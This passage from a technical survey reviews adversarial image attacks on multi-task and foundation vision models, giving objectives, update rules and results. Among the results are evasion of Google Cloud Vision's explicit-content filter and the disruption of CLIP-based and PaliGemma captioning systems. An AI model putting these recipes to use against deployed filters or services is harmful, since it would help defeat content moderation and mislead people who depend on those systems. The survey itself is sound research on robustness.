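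Training with single-step FGSM examples reduced performance on clean images by only 3.58% to 5.54%. Among the models trained this way, training on segmentation alone gave the best protection, with an ARP of 8.83 under DGBA, compared with 9.65 after training on Total and 11.91 after training on DGBA. Zhang and colleagues tested these models only against FGSM attacks, so how well the models would withstand PGD is unknown from these results.

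### A generator with one output per task

Gradient attacks compute each image's perturbation from scratch. Guo and colleagues instead trained a generator that produces perturbations in a single pass. All tasks share its encoder, but each task has its own decoder, so the generator outputs a different perturbation for each task. An attacker who can submit only one image would have to choose one of these perturbations. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not count the method as an attack on all tasks at once.

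The generator's loss uses the logarithm of each task's loss, which Guo and colleagues found important for reducing dominance. Taking the gradient of this logarithm divides each task's gradient by its loss, as DGBA does. However, this balances the tasks' influence on the generator's weights during training, while DGBA balances their influence on the pixels.

They first tested the method on Office-31, which has 4,110 images in 31 categories. Its three tasks share the same categories, but each takes its images from a different source (Amazon's website, a webcam or a digital camera), so the tasks differ in their data but not in their kind of output. With universal perturbations and a budget of 5, their method changed the classifiers' predictions on an average of 88.80% of images, compared with 80.72% for GAP, an earlier method that trains one generator per task. At a budget of 10, the two methods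 were nearly equal, at about 97%.

On NYUv2, where the tasks do differ, the two methods had nearly the same effect when they made a new perturbation for each image. Segmentation mIoU fell from 18.63 to 1.29 with the common encoder and to 1.34 with separate generators. Depth error rose from 0.63 to 1.80 and 1.85 respectively. The common encoder's main advantage was efficiency. It reduced the number of parameters from 3.77 million to 1.33 million and the time to produce three perturbations from 342 to 126 milliseconds.

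The perturbations also transferred to MTAN, a different multi-task model, lowering its segmentation score from 21.00 to 8.84. This is transfer between models rather than between tasks, because each perturbation was still tested on the task it was made for. The paper does not report how the segmentation perturbation affects depth, or how the depth perturbation affects segmentation.

### Harming one task and sparing the rest

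Some attackers want the opposite of DGBA. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* gives the example of an attack that ruins pedestrian segmentation but leaves depth estimation intact. It states the goal as a constrained problem, in which t is the target task:

maximise Lₜ(x + δ), subject to Lᵢ(x + δ) ≤ Lᵢ(x) for every other task i

The perturbation must also stay within the usual budget. In practice, the attack maximises a weighted sum of losses, with a positive weight on the target and negative weights on the other tasks. If a negative weight is too small, that task suffers, and if it is too large, the attack on the target weakens. An automatic version adjusts the weights after every step:

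wᵢ ← wᵢ − λᵢ · [ Lᵢ(x + δ) − Lᵢ(x) ]

Suppose the depth weight is −0.5, λ is 2, and the attack has raised the depth loss from 0.40 to 0.55. The weight becomes −0.5 − 2 × 0.15 = −0.8, so the next step protects depth more strongly. If the depth loss then drops to 0.35, the weight rises to −0.7. Once a task meets its constraint, the attack reduces λ for that task, which keeps the weight from swinging back and forth.

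The table compares the automatic version with an ordinary attack that does not protect the other tasks. Both attacks used PGD on NYUv2 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Under the automatic version, the model performed almost as well on the protected tasks as it did without an attack.

| Target | Attack | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error | Normals error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 46.56 | 40.57 | 23.41 |
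| Segmentation | Ordinary | 10.11 | 78.36 | 36.23 |
| Segmentation | Selective | 12.32 | 39.56 | 23.21 |
| Depth | Ordinary | 14.58 | 240.52 | 41.16 |
| Depth | Selective | 52.83 | 225.11 | 22.36 |
| Normals | Ordinary | 18.91 | 93.36 | 68.05 |
| Normals | Selective | 46.93 | 38.03 | 63.29 |

An attack can spare tasks that rely on the same features as its target while losing little of its effect on the target. A possible explanation comes from the linear model. If the gradients of the target and one other task have a correlation of r, the attacker can remove the part of the target's gradient that points along the other task's gradient. Under an L2 budget, a step in the remaining direction leaves the other task's loss unchanged and does √(1 − r²) times the original damage, which is 87% for a correlation of 0.5 and 44% for 0.9. An image has so many pixel values that an attacker who avoids harming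 two other tasks still has many directions to choose from. The transfer ratios in Zhang's experiments therefore measure how far damage spreads when the attacker does nothing to prevent it.

On Cityscapes, the selective attack sometimes damaged its target task more than the ordinary attack did. It raised the error in disparity, a quantity closely related to depth, from 81.51 to 1,008.44, while the ordinary attack raised it to 824.75. Adding constraints cannot increase the maximum possible damage, so the ordinary attack must have done much less damage than it could have. Perhaps it also gave some weight to the other tasks. The comparison therefore understates how much damage to the target an attacker gives up by being selective.

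Adversarial training again limited the damage but did not stop the attack from being selective. With the same budget, the selective attack raised the disparity error on a defended Cityscapes model to only 122.42 and left the other two scores at or above their clean values. The paper lists identical clean scores for the defended and undefended models, although adversarial training normally changes them, so some of the apparent damage may come from the training rather than the attack.

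The attack also requires the correct answer for every task to compute its loss functions, though an attacker could substitute the model's own outputs on the clean image. Its results are averages over a dataset, so a preserved score does not guarantee that every image's depth map stayed the same. An operator who compared outputs image by image might still notice changes.

A selective attack is possible even when the attacker knows nothing about the target task. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* describes a hypothetical face-recognition system at a building entrance that secretly estimates visitors' age and gender. A visitor may want the door to open but the age and gender estimates to fail. The attacker has neither the head nor any labels for the hidden task, but has full access to the backbone B and at least some access to the visible heads.

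The method relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill when it trains only on new ones. The attacker first fine-tunes a copy of the model on the visible tasks alone. The copy's backbone, B′, keeps the features that those tasks need and loses some that the hidden task needs. The attacker then looks for a perturbation η that makes the original backbone produce the forgetful copy's features, by minimising

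‖ B(x + η) − B′(x) ‖

A penalty keeps the features useful for the visible tasks. On the face dataset CelebA and the clothing dataset DeepFashion, the paper reports that the attack damages hidden tasks at least 20% more than existing attacks that need no access to the target, with limited effect on the visible tasks. Full access to the backbone is a strong requirement, but the paper argues that it is realistic because many developers download a public pretrained backbone and train only the heads.

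## Attacks on internal features when the tasks are unknown

The attack on hidden tasks works because the attacker has the target's own backbone. Someone attacking a commercial image service usually doesn't have it and may not know which tasks the service performs. An attacker who doesn't know the tasks has no losses to combine or balance, but can still download a public classifier and disturb the features in its middle layers, which requires neither a task loss nor a correct label. The altered image should harm other tasks to the extent that the target computes similar features, which it may well do if its backbone was also pretrained on ImageNet.

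### Pushing features away from their clean values

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, maximise the distance between the features of the altered image x′ and those of the original x:

D(x′) = ‖ F(x′) − F(x) ‖₂

F is the output of conv3.3, a layer in the middle of the classifier VGG-16. The attack first adds random noise to the image, because D is at its minimum of zero on the original image and the gradient there gives no direction to move in. It then takes up to 100 steps that increase D, clipping the result to the budget after each step.

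Naseer and colleagues noticed that running iterative FGSM for more steps on Inception v3 distorted internal features less and fooled Inception v4 less often. With momentum, the distortion did not drop. They therefore reasoned that maximising the distortion directly should improve transfer, including to other tasks.

They tested the attack on RetinaNet, a detector, with COCO photographs, and on SegNet-Basic, a segmentation model, with driving scenes:

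| Target | Score | Clean images | Budget of 8 levels | Budget of 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | mAP | 53.78 | 22.75 | 5.16 |
| SegNet-Basic | Pixels labelled correctly | 79.70% | 52.48% | 32.59% |

Compressing the altered images as JPEGs barely helped either model. The stronger setting of total variation minimisation, which smooths an image, raised RetinaNet's score at 8 levels from 22.75 to 32.21 but lowered its score on clean images by 11 points. At 16 levels it recovered only about 4 points.

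The paper reports no other attack on these two models, so it does not show that disturbing features harms other tasks more than an ordinary classification attack would. It compares the attacks only on classifiers. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16 levels, the feature attack lowered Inception v3's accuracy from 95.3% to 5.1%, while MI-FGSM lowered it to 16.9% and DIM to 12.9%. DIM did better against an Inception-ResNet model whose training included adversarial examples, lowering accuracy to 56.3%, compared with 75.3% for the feature attack. Naseer and colleagues attribute this to DIM's use of information about decision boundaries, which their attack does not use.

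### Making features more alike

Dispersion reduction, the method of Lu and colleagues, also attacks a middle layer, but it specifies how the features should change. It minimises their standard deviation, which measures how far they spread around their average. Lu and colleagues took the idea from image contrast. Objects in a photograph become hard to recognise as its contrast falls, and lowering the "contrast" of a feature map might have the same effect on the layers that process it.

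Suppose a layer outputs four features, (3, 1, 0, 0), with a mean of 1. If an attack moves each of them halfway to the mean, they become (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5) and their standard deviation halves. The gap between the first and third features shrinks from 3 to 1.5, which affects any head that relies on that gap, whatever its task. Maximising the distance from the clean features would not guarantee a smaller gap. Changing only the first feature, from 3 to about 4.2, moves the features just as far but widens the gap.

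More generally, suppose a head computes a score w · a by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. If every feature moves a fraction s of the way to the mean ā, the score becomes

w · a′ = w · a − s · ( w · a − ā · Σ wᵢ )

The term in brackets is proportional to the covariance between the weights and the features. If large weights fall on large features, the covariance is positive and the score drops. Lu and colleagues argue that the covariance must be positive for the correct class, since a high score means that the weights and features align, but a high score does not guarantee a positive covariance. For example, with weights (2, 3, 3, 3), the features (3, 1, 0, 0) have a score of 9, and moving them halfway to their mean raises it to 10.

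A lower score also doesn't necessarily change a classifier's answer. If two classes have the weights (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), their scores fall from 3 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5, and the first class still scores higher. But a detector that reports only objects scoring at least 2 would no longer report the object. This fits the sample outputs in the paper's supplement, where Lu and colleagues note that objects, especially small ones, tend to vanish from detections and segmentation maps. The linear example is only a rough guide, because the layer they attack in VGG-16 outputs about 800,000 values for one image, many further layers process them, and a small change to the pixels cannot shrink them all evenly.

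### Tests on public detectors and segmentation models

Lu and colleagues used the ImageNet classifiers VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-152 as surrogates. They altered 1,000 images each from COCO and PASCAL VOC, with a perturbation budget of 16 levels, and tested them on five detectors and two segmentation models. The paper also lists a third segmentation model, DeepLabv3Plus, but reports no scores for it. Dispersion reduction reduced the detectors' average mAP to 12.8 and the segmentation models' average mIoU to 20.0. The best rival attacks reduced them to 16.7 (TI combined with DIM) and 25.9 (DIM). Lu and colleagues report that their results are 52% and 31% lower than the best rival's, but the averages are only about 23% lower in both cases.

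Even that overstates the advantage of dispersion reduction. Lu and colleagues ran it only with 100 larger steps, but they ran each rival attack twice, with 20 small steps and with 100 larger ones, and averaged the two results. If only the stronger runs are counted, the best rivals average 14.7 mAP and 23.3 mIoU, and the lead shrinks from 3.9 points to about 2 in detection and from 5.9 to about 3 in segmentation.

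The supplement includes a run of dispersion reduction with 20 small steps, which allows a fairer comparison. These are the mAP scores that remained when the surrogate was VGG-16 and the target was Faster R-CNN on COCO:

| Attack | 20 small steps | 100 larger steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| DIM | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| TI with DIM | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Dispersion reduction | 2.9 | 2.5 |

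The extra steps roughly halve the score that remains after PGD but make little difference to dispersion reduction. Dispersion reduction therefore still leads on this target under equal settings, and its lead is widest when computation is limited. In a smaller experiment by Lu and colleagues, with a budget of 8 levels and identical steps for every attack, dispersion reduction also did the most damage in five of six comparisons.

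In Dong's tests of transfer between classifiers, iterative FGSM grew weaker with more steps, but none of the attacks on detectors did, even at 500 steps. Lu and colleagues conclude that overfitting to the surrogate is not a problem across tasks, although they tested this on only four detectors.

The attack's success also depends on the target model. In detection, dispersion reduction had the best result in 25 of 30 comparisons, and the five exceptions were all on YOLOv3. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and VOC images, it reduced YOLOv3 to 38.2 mAP and Faster R-CNN to 2.8. YOLOv3 was the only target with a DarkNet backbone, which may explain part of the difference, but it was also the only YOLO detector tested, so these results can't separate the effect of the backbone from that of the detector design.

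Changing the surrogate made more difference than changing the attack. Dispersion reduction lowered mAP to an average of 9.8 with VGG-16 and 17.5 with Inception v3. TI with DIM, which uses a conventional classification loss, lowered it to 11.9 with VGG-16 in its stronger setting, so it was more effective than dispersion reduction with Inception v3. Naseer and colleagues also found VGG-16 to be an unusually good surrogate, and report that Inception and ResNet models did not allow enough feature distortion within the perturbation budget.

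Using all three surrogates together hardly helped. The combined attack left Faster R-CNN at 2.53 mAP, compared with 2.46 for VGG-16 alone, and YOLOv3 at 19.2, compared with 19.8. Dong's team had gained a great deal from combining surrogates, though, in attacks between classifiers. Lu and colleagues do not recommend the combination because it adds so much computation.

### Which features to disturb

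Lu and colleagues expected attacks on middle layers to work best, and with VGG-16 they did. In the early layers, the small pixel budget limits how much an attack can reduce the standard deviation of the features, and near the output the standard deviation is already small. Attacking the middle layers produced the largest drop in standard deviation and did the most damage to other models, so an attacker could choose a layer by measuring that drop on the surrogate, without access to a target.

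The rule is less reliable for other surrogates. *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019), an earlier version of the work, compared attacks on shallow, middle and deep layers using 1,000 ImageNet images. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, attacking the middle layer worked best against two classifiers, but attacking the deep layer did more damage to both detectors. It left RetinaNet with 20.5 mAP, compared with 29.5 for the middle layer. An attacker who picked the layer by testing on classifiers would have chosen the weaker option for detection. The 2020 experiments still used the middle layer of ResNet-152, so they may understate how effective dispersion reduction can be with that surrogate.

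The attack's strength also depends on which feature values it flattens. When Lu and colleagues reduced the spread of only the largest 20% of feature values in VGG-16, Faster R-CNN scored 18.1 mAP, compared with 2.9 when they flattened all the values. Making the strongest features equal to one another apparently leaves them standing out from the rest. With VGG-16, limiting the attack to one region of the image weakened it much less. Faster R-CNN scored 3.2 when the attack altered only the pixels inside a box around the strongest features, half the height and half the width of the image. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the same restriction raised the score from 10.5 to 15.5.

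### Scores without an attack

A detector's score of 2.5 under attack means little without its score on clean images, and Lu and colleagues do not give clean COCO or VOC scores for their targets. The altered images were also only 224 or 299 pixels a side, depending on the surrogate, and shrinking a photograph to that size could lower a detector's score even without an attack.

Their additional tests on 5,000 ImageNet images avoid this problem. Many ImageNet images lack the necessary boxes and outlines, so the tests use each model's output on the clean image as the correct answer, which makes the clean score 100 by definition. Dispersion reduction lowered the average score to 7.4 in detection and 16.9 in segmentation, so most of the original output was gone.

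The same tests show that a cross-task attack does not need a task-free loss. Plain PGD, which was used only to make VGG-16 misclassify the image, reduced Faster R-CNN's score to 2.8 out of 100 after 100 steps, compared with 1.2 for dispersion reduction. That difference is small compared with the damage both attacks caused.

### Tests on Google's image services

Lu and colleagues also attacked four services in Google Cloud Vision, whose models they could not inspect. The services name the content of an image, locate objects, flag explicit pictures and read text. The attackers built each altered image on a single public classifier and did not use the services' answers to improve it. They again treated the output on each clean image as correct, which sets the starting score at 100. These are the scores that remained with VGG-16 as the surrogate:

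| Service and score | MI-FGSM | DIM | Dispersion reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels, accuracy | 41% | 39% | 23% |
| Objects, mAP | 42.6 | 36.5 | 32.9 |
| Explicit content, accuracy | 62% | 57% | 35% |
| Text location, average precision | 38.2 | 29.9 | 20.9 |
| Words read correctly | 15.9% | 16.1% | 4.1% |

With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, dispersion reduction again did the most damage on every measure except text location, where DIM was slightly ahead.

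Google charges for each query, so the tests used only 100 images from each dataset. With samples this small, random variation alone could shift a percentage by up to about 10 points either way. The 22-point gap in the explicit-content test is probably not due to chance, but the 3.6-point gap in object detection could be. The two rival attacks ran for their usual 20 steps, without the stronger settings that had helped them against public detectors. The results may therefore overstate the advantage of dispersion reduction, but all three attacks still did serious damage.

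The tests also don't show whether the spammer from Lu's example could get one picture past both the text reader and the explicit-content filter. Lu and colleagues tested the text reader on ordinary photographs containing text and the filter on pornographic images, but didn't check whether the text reader also failed on the pornographic images. The tests of image labelling and object detection both used ImageNet pictures, but the paper doesn't report how many images made both services fail, so it is unknown how often one image fools even two services.

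Jia and colleagues had already published the same results in 2019, so these figures describe services that Google ran years ago. At that time, an attacker could damage several commercial services with a public classifier and no trial queries. We can't infer from these figures how Google's current models would respond.

### Redirecting attention

*Cross-Task Attack* (2024) argues that feature extractors differ too much between tasks and models for this approach to work well. It instead examines which regions of an image a model relies on. Grad-CAM, a method for explaining a network's output, produces a heatmap of these regions from the last convolutional features and their gradients. The heatmaps for classification, detection and segmentation differ, so an attack that draws a classifier's attention away from one region may shift it to one that a detector uses.

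The method first computes a heatmap with one model for each of the three tasks. It averages the three maps, rescales the result to run from 0 to 1, and subtracts it from 1. The outcome, called the anti-attention map, is high where the models pay little attention. A generator network then learns to produce perturbations that make a ResNet-50 classifier's heatmap match this map. Its loss is

L = (1/N) Σ ( A_anti − A_adv )²

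where N is the number of pixels, A_anti is the anti-attention map and A_adv is the classifier's heatmap on the altered image. The training needs no human labels, and once it is complete, the generator can perturb a new image in a single pass.

The paper describes the combined map as a union of the regions that the tasks use, but averaging does not produce a union. If one task gives a region a value of 0.9 and the other two give it 0, the average is 0.3. Without rescaling, the anti-attention value is 0.7, which encourages the generator to direct attention to a region that one task relies on. Taking the highest of the three values at each pixel would be closer to the stated aim.

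The experiments include dispersion reduction, random noise and S²I-SI-TI-DIM, which combines several methods for improving transfer between classifiers and uses a classification loss. The table gives the scores at a budget of 16 levels, with accuracy for the first two models, mAP for the next two and mIoU for the last two:

| Target | Clean | Random noise | Dispersion reduction | Combined classification attack | Attention-shift generator |
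|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 46.2 | 0.7 | 7.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 80.8 | 72.1 | 64.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| YOLOv3 | 59.4 | 53.7 | 38.0 | 27.1 | 19.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 51.2 | 44.7 | 30.9 | 18.9 | 16.5 |
| DeepLabv3 | 76.3 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 38.1 | 32.1 |
| FCN | 70.3 | 64.2 | 50.0 | 29.5 | 22.7 |

The generator did the most damage to all four detection and segmentation models, but its lead depends on the budget. At 10 levels, it left Faster R-CNN with 31.1 mAP and DeepLabv3 with 58.7 mIoU, practically the same as the combined classification attack, which left 31.4 and 59.2.

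The generator also had an advantage over the other attacks because it learned from the heatmaps of a detector and a segmentation model. These were different models from the targets but performed the same tasks. The generator is therefore better suited to an attacker who can guess the likely tasks than to one who knows nothing about them. The paper does not test a generator trained on the classifier's heatmap alone, which would show how much the other two models contribute.

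### Conflicting results for dispersion reduction

In the 2024 tests, the combined classification attack beat dispersion reduction on every target, which reverses the ranking that Lu and colleagues reported against older classification attacks. The combined attack is stronger than those older rivals, but this does not explain the whole conflict, because dispersion reduction's own results also changed. These are the scores it left on VOC images in the two sets of experiments, both with a budget of 16 levels:

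| Target | 2020 experiments, VGG-16 surrogate | 2024 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 38.2 | 38.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.8 | 30.9 |
| DeepLabv3 | 21.8 | 59.1 |
| FCN | 14.4 | 50.0 |

The results for YOLOv3 match almost exactly, while the others differ by 28 to 37 points. *Cross-Task Attack* used dispersion reduction's default settings, but its target models were trained on VOC, whereas Lu and colleagues list weights trained on COCO, with VOC's classes for the segmentation models. Different image sizes or backbones could also have contributed. Without clean scores from 2020, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from weaker targets and how much from a stronger attack.

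A fair rerun would use the same surrogate, number of steps and target weights for both attacks, and would report the clean scores at the size of the altered images. The surrogate needs particular care, because switching from VGG-16 to Inception v3 changed the 2020 results more than switching attacks did. *Cross-Task Attack* does not name the classifier it used to build the combined attack.

Smaller changes to dispersion reduction have not closed the gap. *Boosting cross-task adversarial attack with random blur* adds random erasing and Gaussian blur to the steps of an iterative attack, so the perturbation depends less on one image's fine details. When *Cross-Task Attack* combined random blur with dispersion reduction, scores at 16 levels fell by only another 0.4 to 1.6 points.

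Adversarial training weakened dispersion reduction further. On a defended FCN model, *Cross-Task Attack* reports a clean mIoU of 59.7. At a budget of 10 levels, dispersion reduction lowered this only to 58.7, less of a drop than random noise caused (57.9). The defence did not stop the attention-shift generator, which lowered the score to 46.7 at the same budget and to 24.1 at 16 levels.

All the public models in these experiments are older convolutional networks. Many current vision systems use transformers, and the driving tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that attacks built on convolutional networks transfer less well to them. Attacks on VGG-16 features may therefore work less well on these systems than they did on the detectors of 2020. The large drops in this section are best treated as results for those earlier networks, and estimating the effect on current systems would require repeating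 the tests on transformer backbones.

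## Pretrained encoders used by many downstream models

Naseer's and Lu's attacks could only work if the target computed features similar to those of a public classifier. Many current systems contain a public network, so an attacker does not have to guess whether the features are similar. Training a good image encoder takes a lot of data and computing power, so developers usually download one and build on it. The encoder turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its content, and other components use the embedding to perform a task. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text, so that an image and its text get similar embeddings. DINO and its successor DINOv2 learned from images without labels.

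An image search engine can compare CLIP embeddings without further training. For detection and segmentation, developers add layers that produce boxes or pixel labels, as in DenseCLIP, ZegCLIP and *MTA-CLIP* (2024). Chat systems that accept images, such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, connect a CLIP encoder to a language model.

If the developer freezes the encoder, the system's output for an image x is h(f(x)), where f is the encoder and h is everything after it. The attacker can ignore h because h receives only f(x), not the image. Suppose someone altered a photograph of a dog so that f gave it the same embedding as a photograph of a harbour. A classifier, a search engine and a caption generator built on f would all respond as if they had received the harbour photograph. The two heads of the driving model also shared an encoder, but here the heads may belong to different companies.

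### Moving an embedding away from its original value

An attacker who only wants to cause errors doesn't need a harbour. It is usually enough to move the embedding far from where it started. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, do this by minimising

cos( f(x′) − μ, f(x) − μ )

within the usual limit on the size of the change. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. μ is the average embedding of a set of training images.

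Subtracting μ matters when all embeddings lie far from zero in roughly the same direction. For example, if μ is (10, 0), the clean embedding is (11, 1) and the altered embedding is (9, −1), the raw embeddings have a similarity of 0.98, so the attack appears to have achieved almost nothing. Subtracting μ gives (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which have a similarity of −1. In tests on four encoders, the subtraction helped only a little. The largest improvement was a drop in accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2%.

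The attack runs 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. The printed algorithm starts from the unaltered image, but a working version presumably needs a little random noise first, for the same reason Naseer's attack does. Pulfer and colleagues also fixed most perturbations at a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 brightness levels. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) presents another task-agnostic attack, designed for encoders that use attention.

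### One frozen encoder, two heads

DINOv2 is a vision transformer that outputs a vector for each small square of the image, called a patch token, and a class token that summarises the whole image. Pulfer and colleagues froze the encoder and trained one head for classification and another for segmentation, both on PASCAL VOC. They then attacked the tokens without using the heads, and compared the results with attacks on each head's own loss. The table gives the scores under these attacks for two sizes of the encoder.

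| What the attack targets | Accuracy, small encoder | mIoU, small encoder | Accuracy, larger encoder | mIoU, larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Classification loss | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Segmentation loss | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

The attack on the patch tokens damaged each task about as much as an attack designed for that task. The attacks on a single head also transferred to the other task, though unequally. The classification attack did 85% and 93% as much damage to segmentation as a direct attack, while the segmentation attack did only 58% and 55% as much damage to classification.

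The design of the heads may explain this asymmetry. In a later experiment in the paper, the segmentation head reads the class token along with every patch token. If it did so here too, an attack that corrupted the class token would have corrupted an input to every pixel's prediction.

The mIoU also doesn't show what kind of damage occurred. In most of the sample outputs in the paper's supplement, the classification attack changed an object's label but left its outline nearly intact.

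Attacking the last layer did the most damage. An attack on the class token at layer 5 of 12 left the small encoder with 89.8% accuracy, compared with 7.5% for the same attack at the last layer. Lu's dispersion reduction worked best on the middle layers of VGG-16, but that attack had to transfer to other networks, whereas here the heads take their input from the last layer of the attacked encoder.

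The attack also worked on other systems, in each case with the victim's own encoder:

- For retrieval of photographs of Oxford buildings with the small DINOv2, mAP on the easy queries fell from 82.1 to 0.6.
- CLIP's accuracy at matching ImageNet images with class names fell from 56% to 0.03%.
- PaliGemma, which combines an encoder called SigLIP with a language model, lost most of its captioning score. Its CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, fell from 131.4 to 16.4.
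- PaliGemma's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 38.7% on questions about numbers, but only from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes/no questions, perhaps because a language model can often guess those from the wording.

The attacks on PaliGemma needed gradients only from the encoder, so the attacker never had to run the much larger language model.

### When the developer changes the encoder

Many developers adapt the encoder to their task instead of freezing it. One cheap way is LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains small matrices that are added to them. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Pulfer and colleagues adapted three encoders to ImageNet classification in both ways, then attacked them with images built on the public originals. These are the accuracies that remained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

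| Encoder | Frozen | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

LoRA gave almost no protection, while full fine-tuning removed most of the attack's effect. The fully fine-tuned DINOv2 scored higher under attack than the frozen version did on clean images (90.5%). The paper does not list clean scores for the fine-tuned models, so the exact drop in their scores is unknown.

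Images built on one encoder also rarely fooled a different one, but stronger attacks made this more common. With perturbations of about 6 levels built on an encoder called iBOT, DINOv2's accuracy was 85.5% under PGD and 39.2% under SIA, which applies random transformations to parts of the image before each gradient calculation. A stronger attack might likewise do more damage to fully fine-tuned encoders than the table suggests.

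### Attacks on CLIP and the models built from it

Liu and colleagues studied CLIP and models derived from it. The original CLIP performed text retrieval, which they call a coarse task because it depends on the overall content of an image. DenseCLIP performed detection and ZegCLIP performed segmentation, which are fine-grained tasks. Each derived model had the same backbone design as the CLIP model it was paired with.

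The abstract claims that examples built on fine-grained tasks often transfer better than those built on coarse ones. The direct tests do not support this, since the attack on CLIP transferred slightly better than the attack on DenseCLIP. The paper also describes examples built on derived models as largely ineffective against the original CLIP. For ZegCLIP, it reports no direct transfer in either direction.

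The claim rests instead on experiments that attack both models in turn. The proposed method, MT-AdvCLIP, adds two perturbations:

δ = δ_task + δ_clip

In the first stage, ten steps of PGD raise the detection loss with a budget of 6/255. In the second, ten more steps add a change of at most 2/255 that maximises

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ · log( pᵢ / qᵢ )

Here p and q are the probabilities that CLIP assigns to a list of candidate texts for the clean and the altered image. The sum grows when the texts that CLIP favoured for the clean image become unlikely. The total budget is 8/255, the same as for the other attacks in this table of relative losses:

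| Attack | Loss in detection | Loss in retrieval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on CLIP | 15.8% | 99.8% | 57.8% |
| PGD on DenseCLIP | 100.0% | 9.0% | 54.5% |
| Joint attack on the summed losses | 100.0% | 15.7% | 57.9% |
| Dispersion amplification | 99.9% | 8.5% | 54.2% |
| Co-Attack | 15.0% | 99.9% | 57.5% |
| SGA | 21.7% | 99.9% | 60.8% |
| MT-AdvCLIP | 78.8% | 99.5% | 89.2% |

Dispersion amplification is an earlier multi-task attack, and Co-Attack and SGA target models that match images with text. Only MT-AdvCLIP badly damages both segmentation and retrieval. When ZegCLIP replaced DenseCLIP, MT-AdvCLIP reduced segmentation performance by 74.9% and retrieval performance by 91.7%.

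These results show that one small perturbation can defeat both models. They provide little evidence about transfer, because MT-AdvCLIP is tested on the same two models whose gradients it uses. Liu and colleagues do not test a rescaled sum such as DGBA, which might have made the detection gradient less dominant without separate stages.

The paper reports that its method improves average success by over 39% compared with existing methods, but it does not name the baseline. In the table above, MT-AdvCLIP leads SGA, the best earlier attack, by 28 points and the joint attack by 31. The 39% figure probably comes from a second table in the paper, which lists the joint attack's effect on retrieval as 0% instead of 15.7%. With that value, the joint attack would average 50% and MT-AdvCLIP would lead it by 39.15 points.

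The second table compares different orders and budgets:

| First attack | Second attack | Loss in detection | Loss in retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 6/255 | Detection, 2/255 | 58.5% | 98.6% |
| CLIP, 2/255 | Detection, 6/255 | 98.0% | 14.5% |
| Detection, 2/255 | CLIP, 6/255 | 60.7% | 99.4% |
| Detection, 6/255 | CLIP, 2/255 | 89.8% | 99.4% |

These results only partly support the claim by Liu and colleagues that perturbations from fine-grained tasks hold up better under later changes. The results support it when the first perturbation is small, since detection still loses 60.7% in the third row and retrieval loses only 14.5% in the second. When the first perturbation is large, the one built on CLIP holds up at least as well (98.6% against 89.8%). The paper also gives different figures for the same settings elsewhere, with a detection loss of 40.0% for the third row and 78.8% for the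 fourth.

### Is it the task or the weights?

The weak transfer between CLIP and DenseCLIP could come from the change in task or the change in weights. In the DINOv2 experiments, an attack kept 55% to 93% of its effect when the encoder stayed frozen and only the task changed, but lost most of its effect when the task stayed the same and full fine-tuning changed the weights. The losses of 9% and 15% between CLIP and DenseCLIP look much more like the second case, so the difference in fine-tuned weights is a more likely explanation than the difference in tasks.

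The comparison is indirect, because the two papers used different encoders, tasks and perturbation strengths. A more direct test would freeze the original CLIP encoder, as in the experiment proposed earlier, and attack a detection head trained on it. If the attack reduced retrieval performance by 50% or more, instead of 9%, the weights would account for most of the gap.

Controlled tests also don't support the idea that fine-grained tasks make better sources. On the frozen DINOv2, the classification attack transferred to segmentation better than the segmentation attack transferred to classification. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested universal perturbations from an older method, GD-UAP, built once on a classifier and once on a segmentation model, both with ResNet-152 backbones. The classifier's perturbation reduced the classification accuracy of nine CLIP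 encoders by an average of 40.7%, compared with 34.6% for the segmentation model's. In text retrieval, the reductions were 33.7% and 26.5%. The test gave the classifier an advantage, because both target tasks are closer to classification than to segmentation.

### One perturbation for many encoders

An attacker may know that a system uses some version of CLIP but not which one. X-Transfer, the method of Huang and colleagues, is meant for this situation. It searches for a universal perturbation δ by minimising

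average over images and encoders of cos( f(x + δ), f(x) )

with a budget of 12/255. The images come from ImageNet and the encoders from a pool of 16, 32 or 64 public CLIP models. Computing gradients for the whole pool at every step would be slow, so the attack picks a few encoders each time, those with the highest values of

Rᵢ + √( 2 · ln n / nᵢ )

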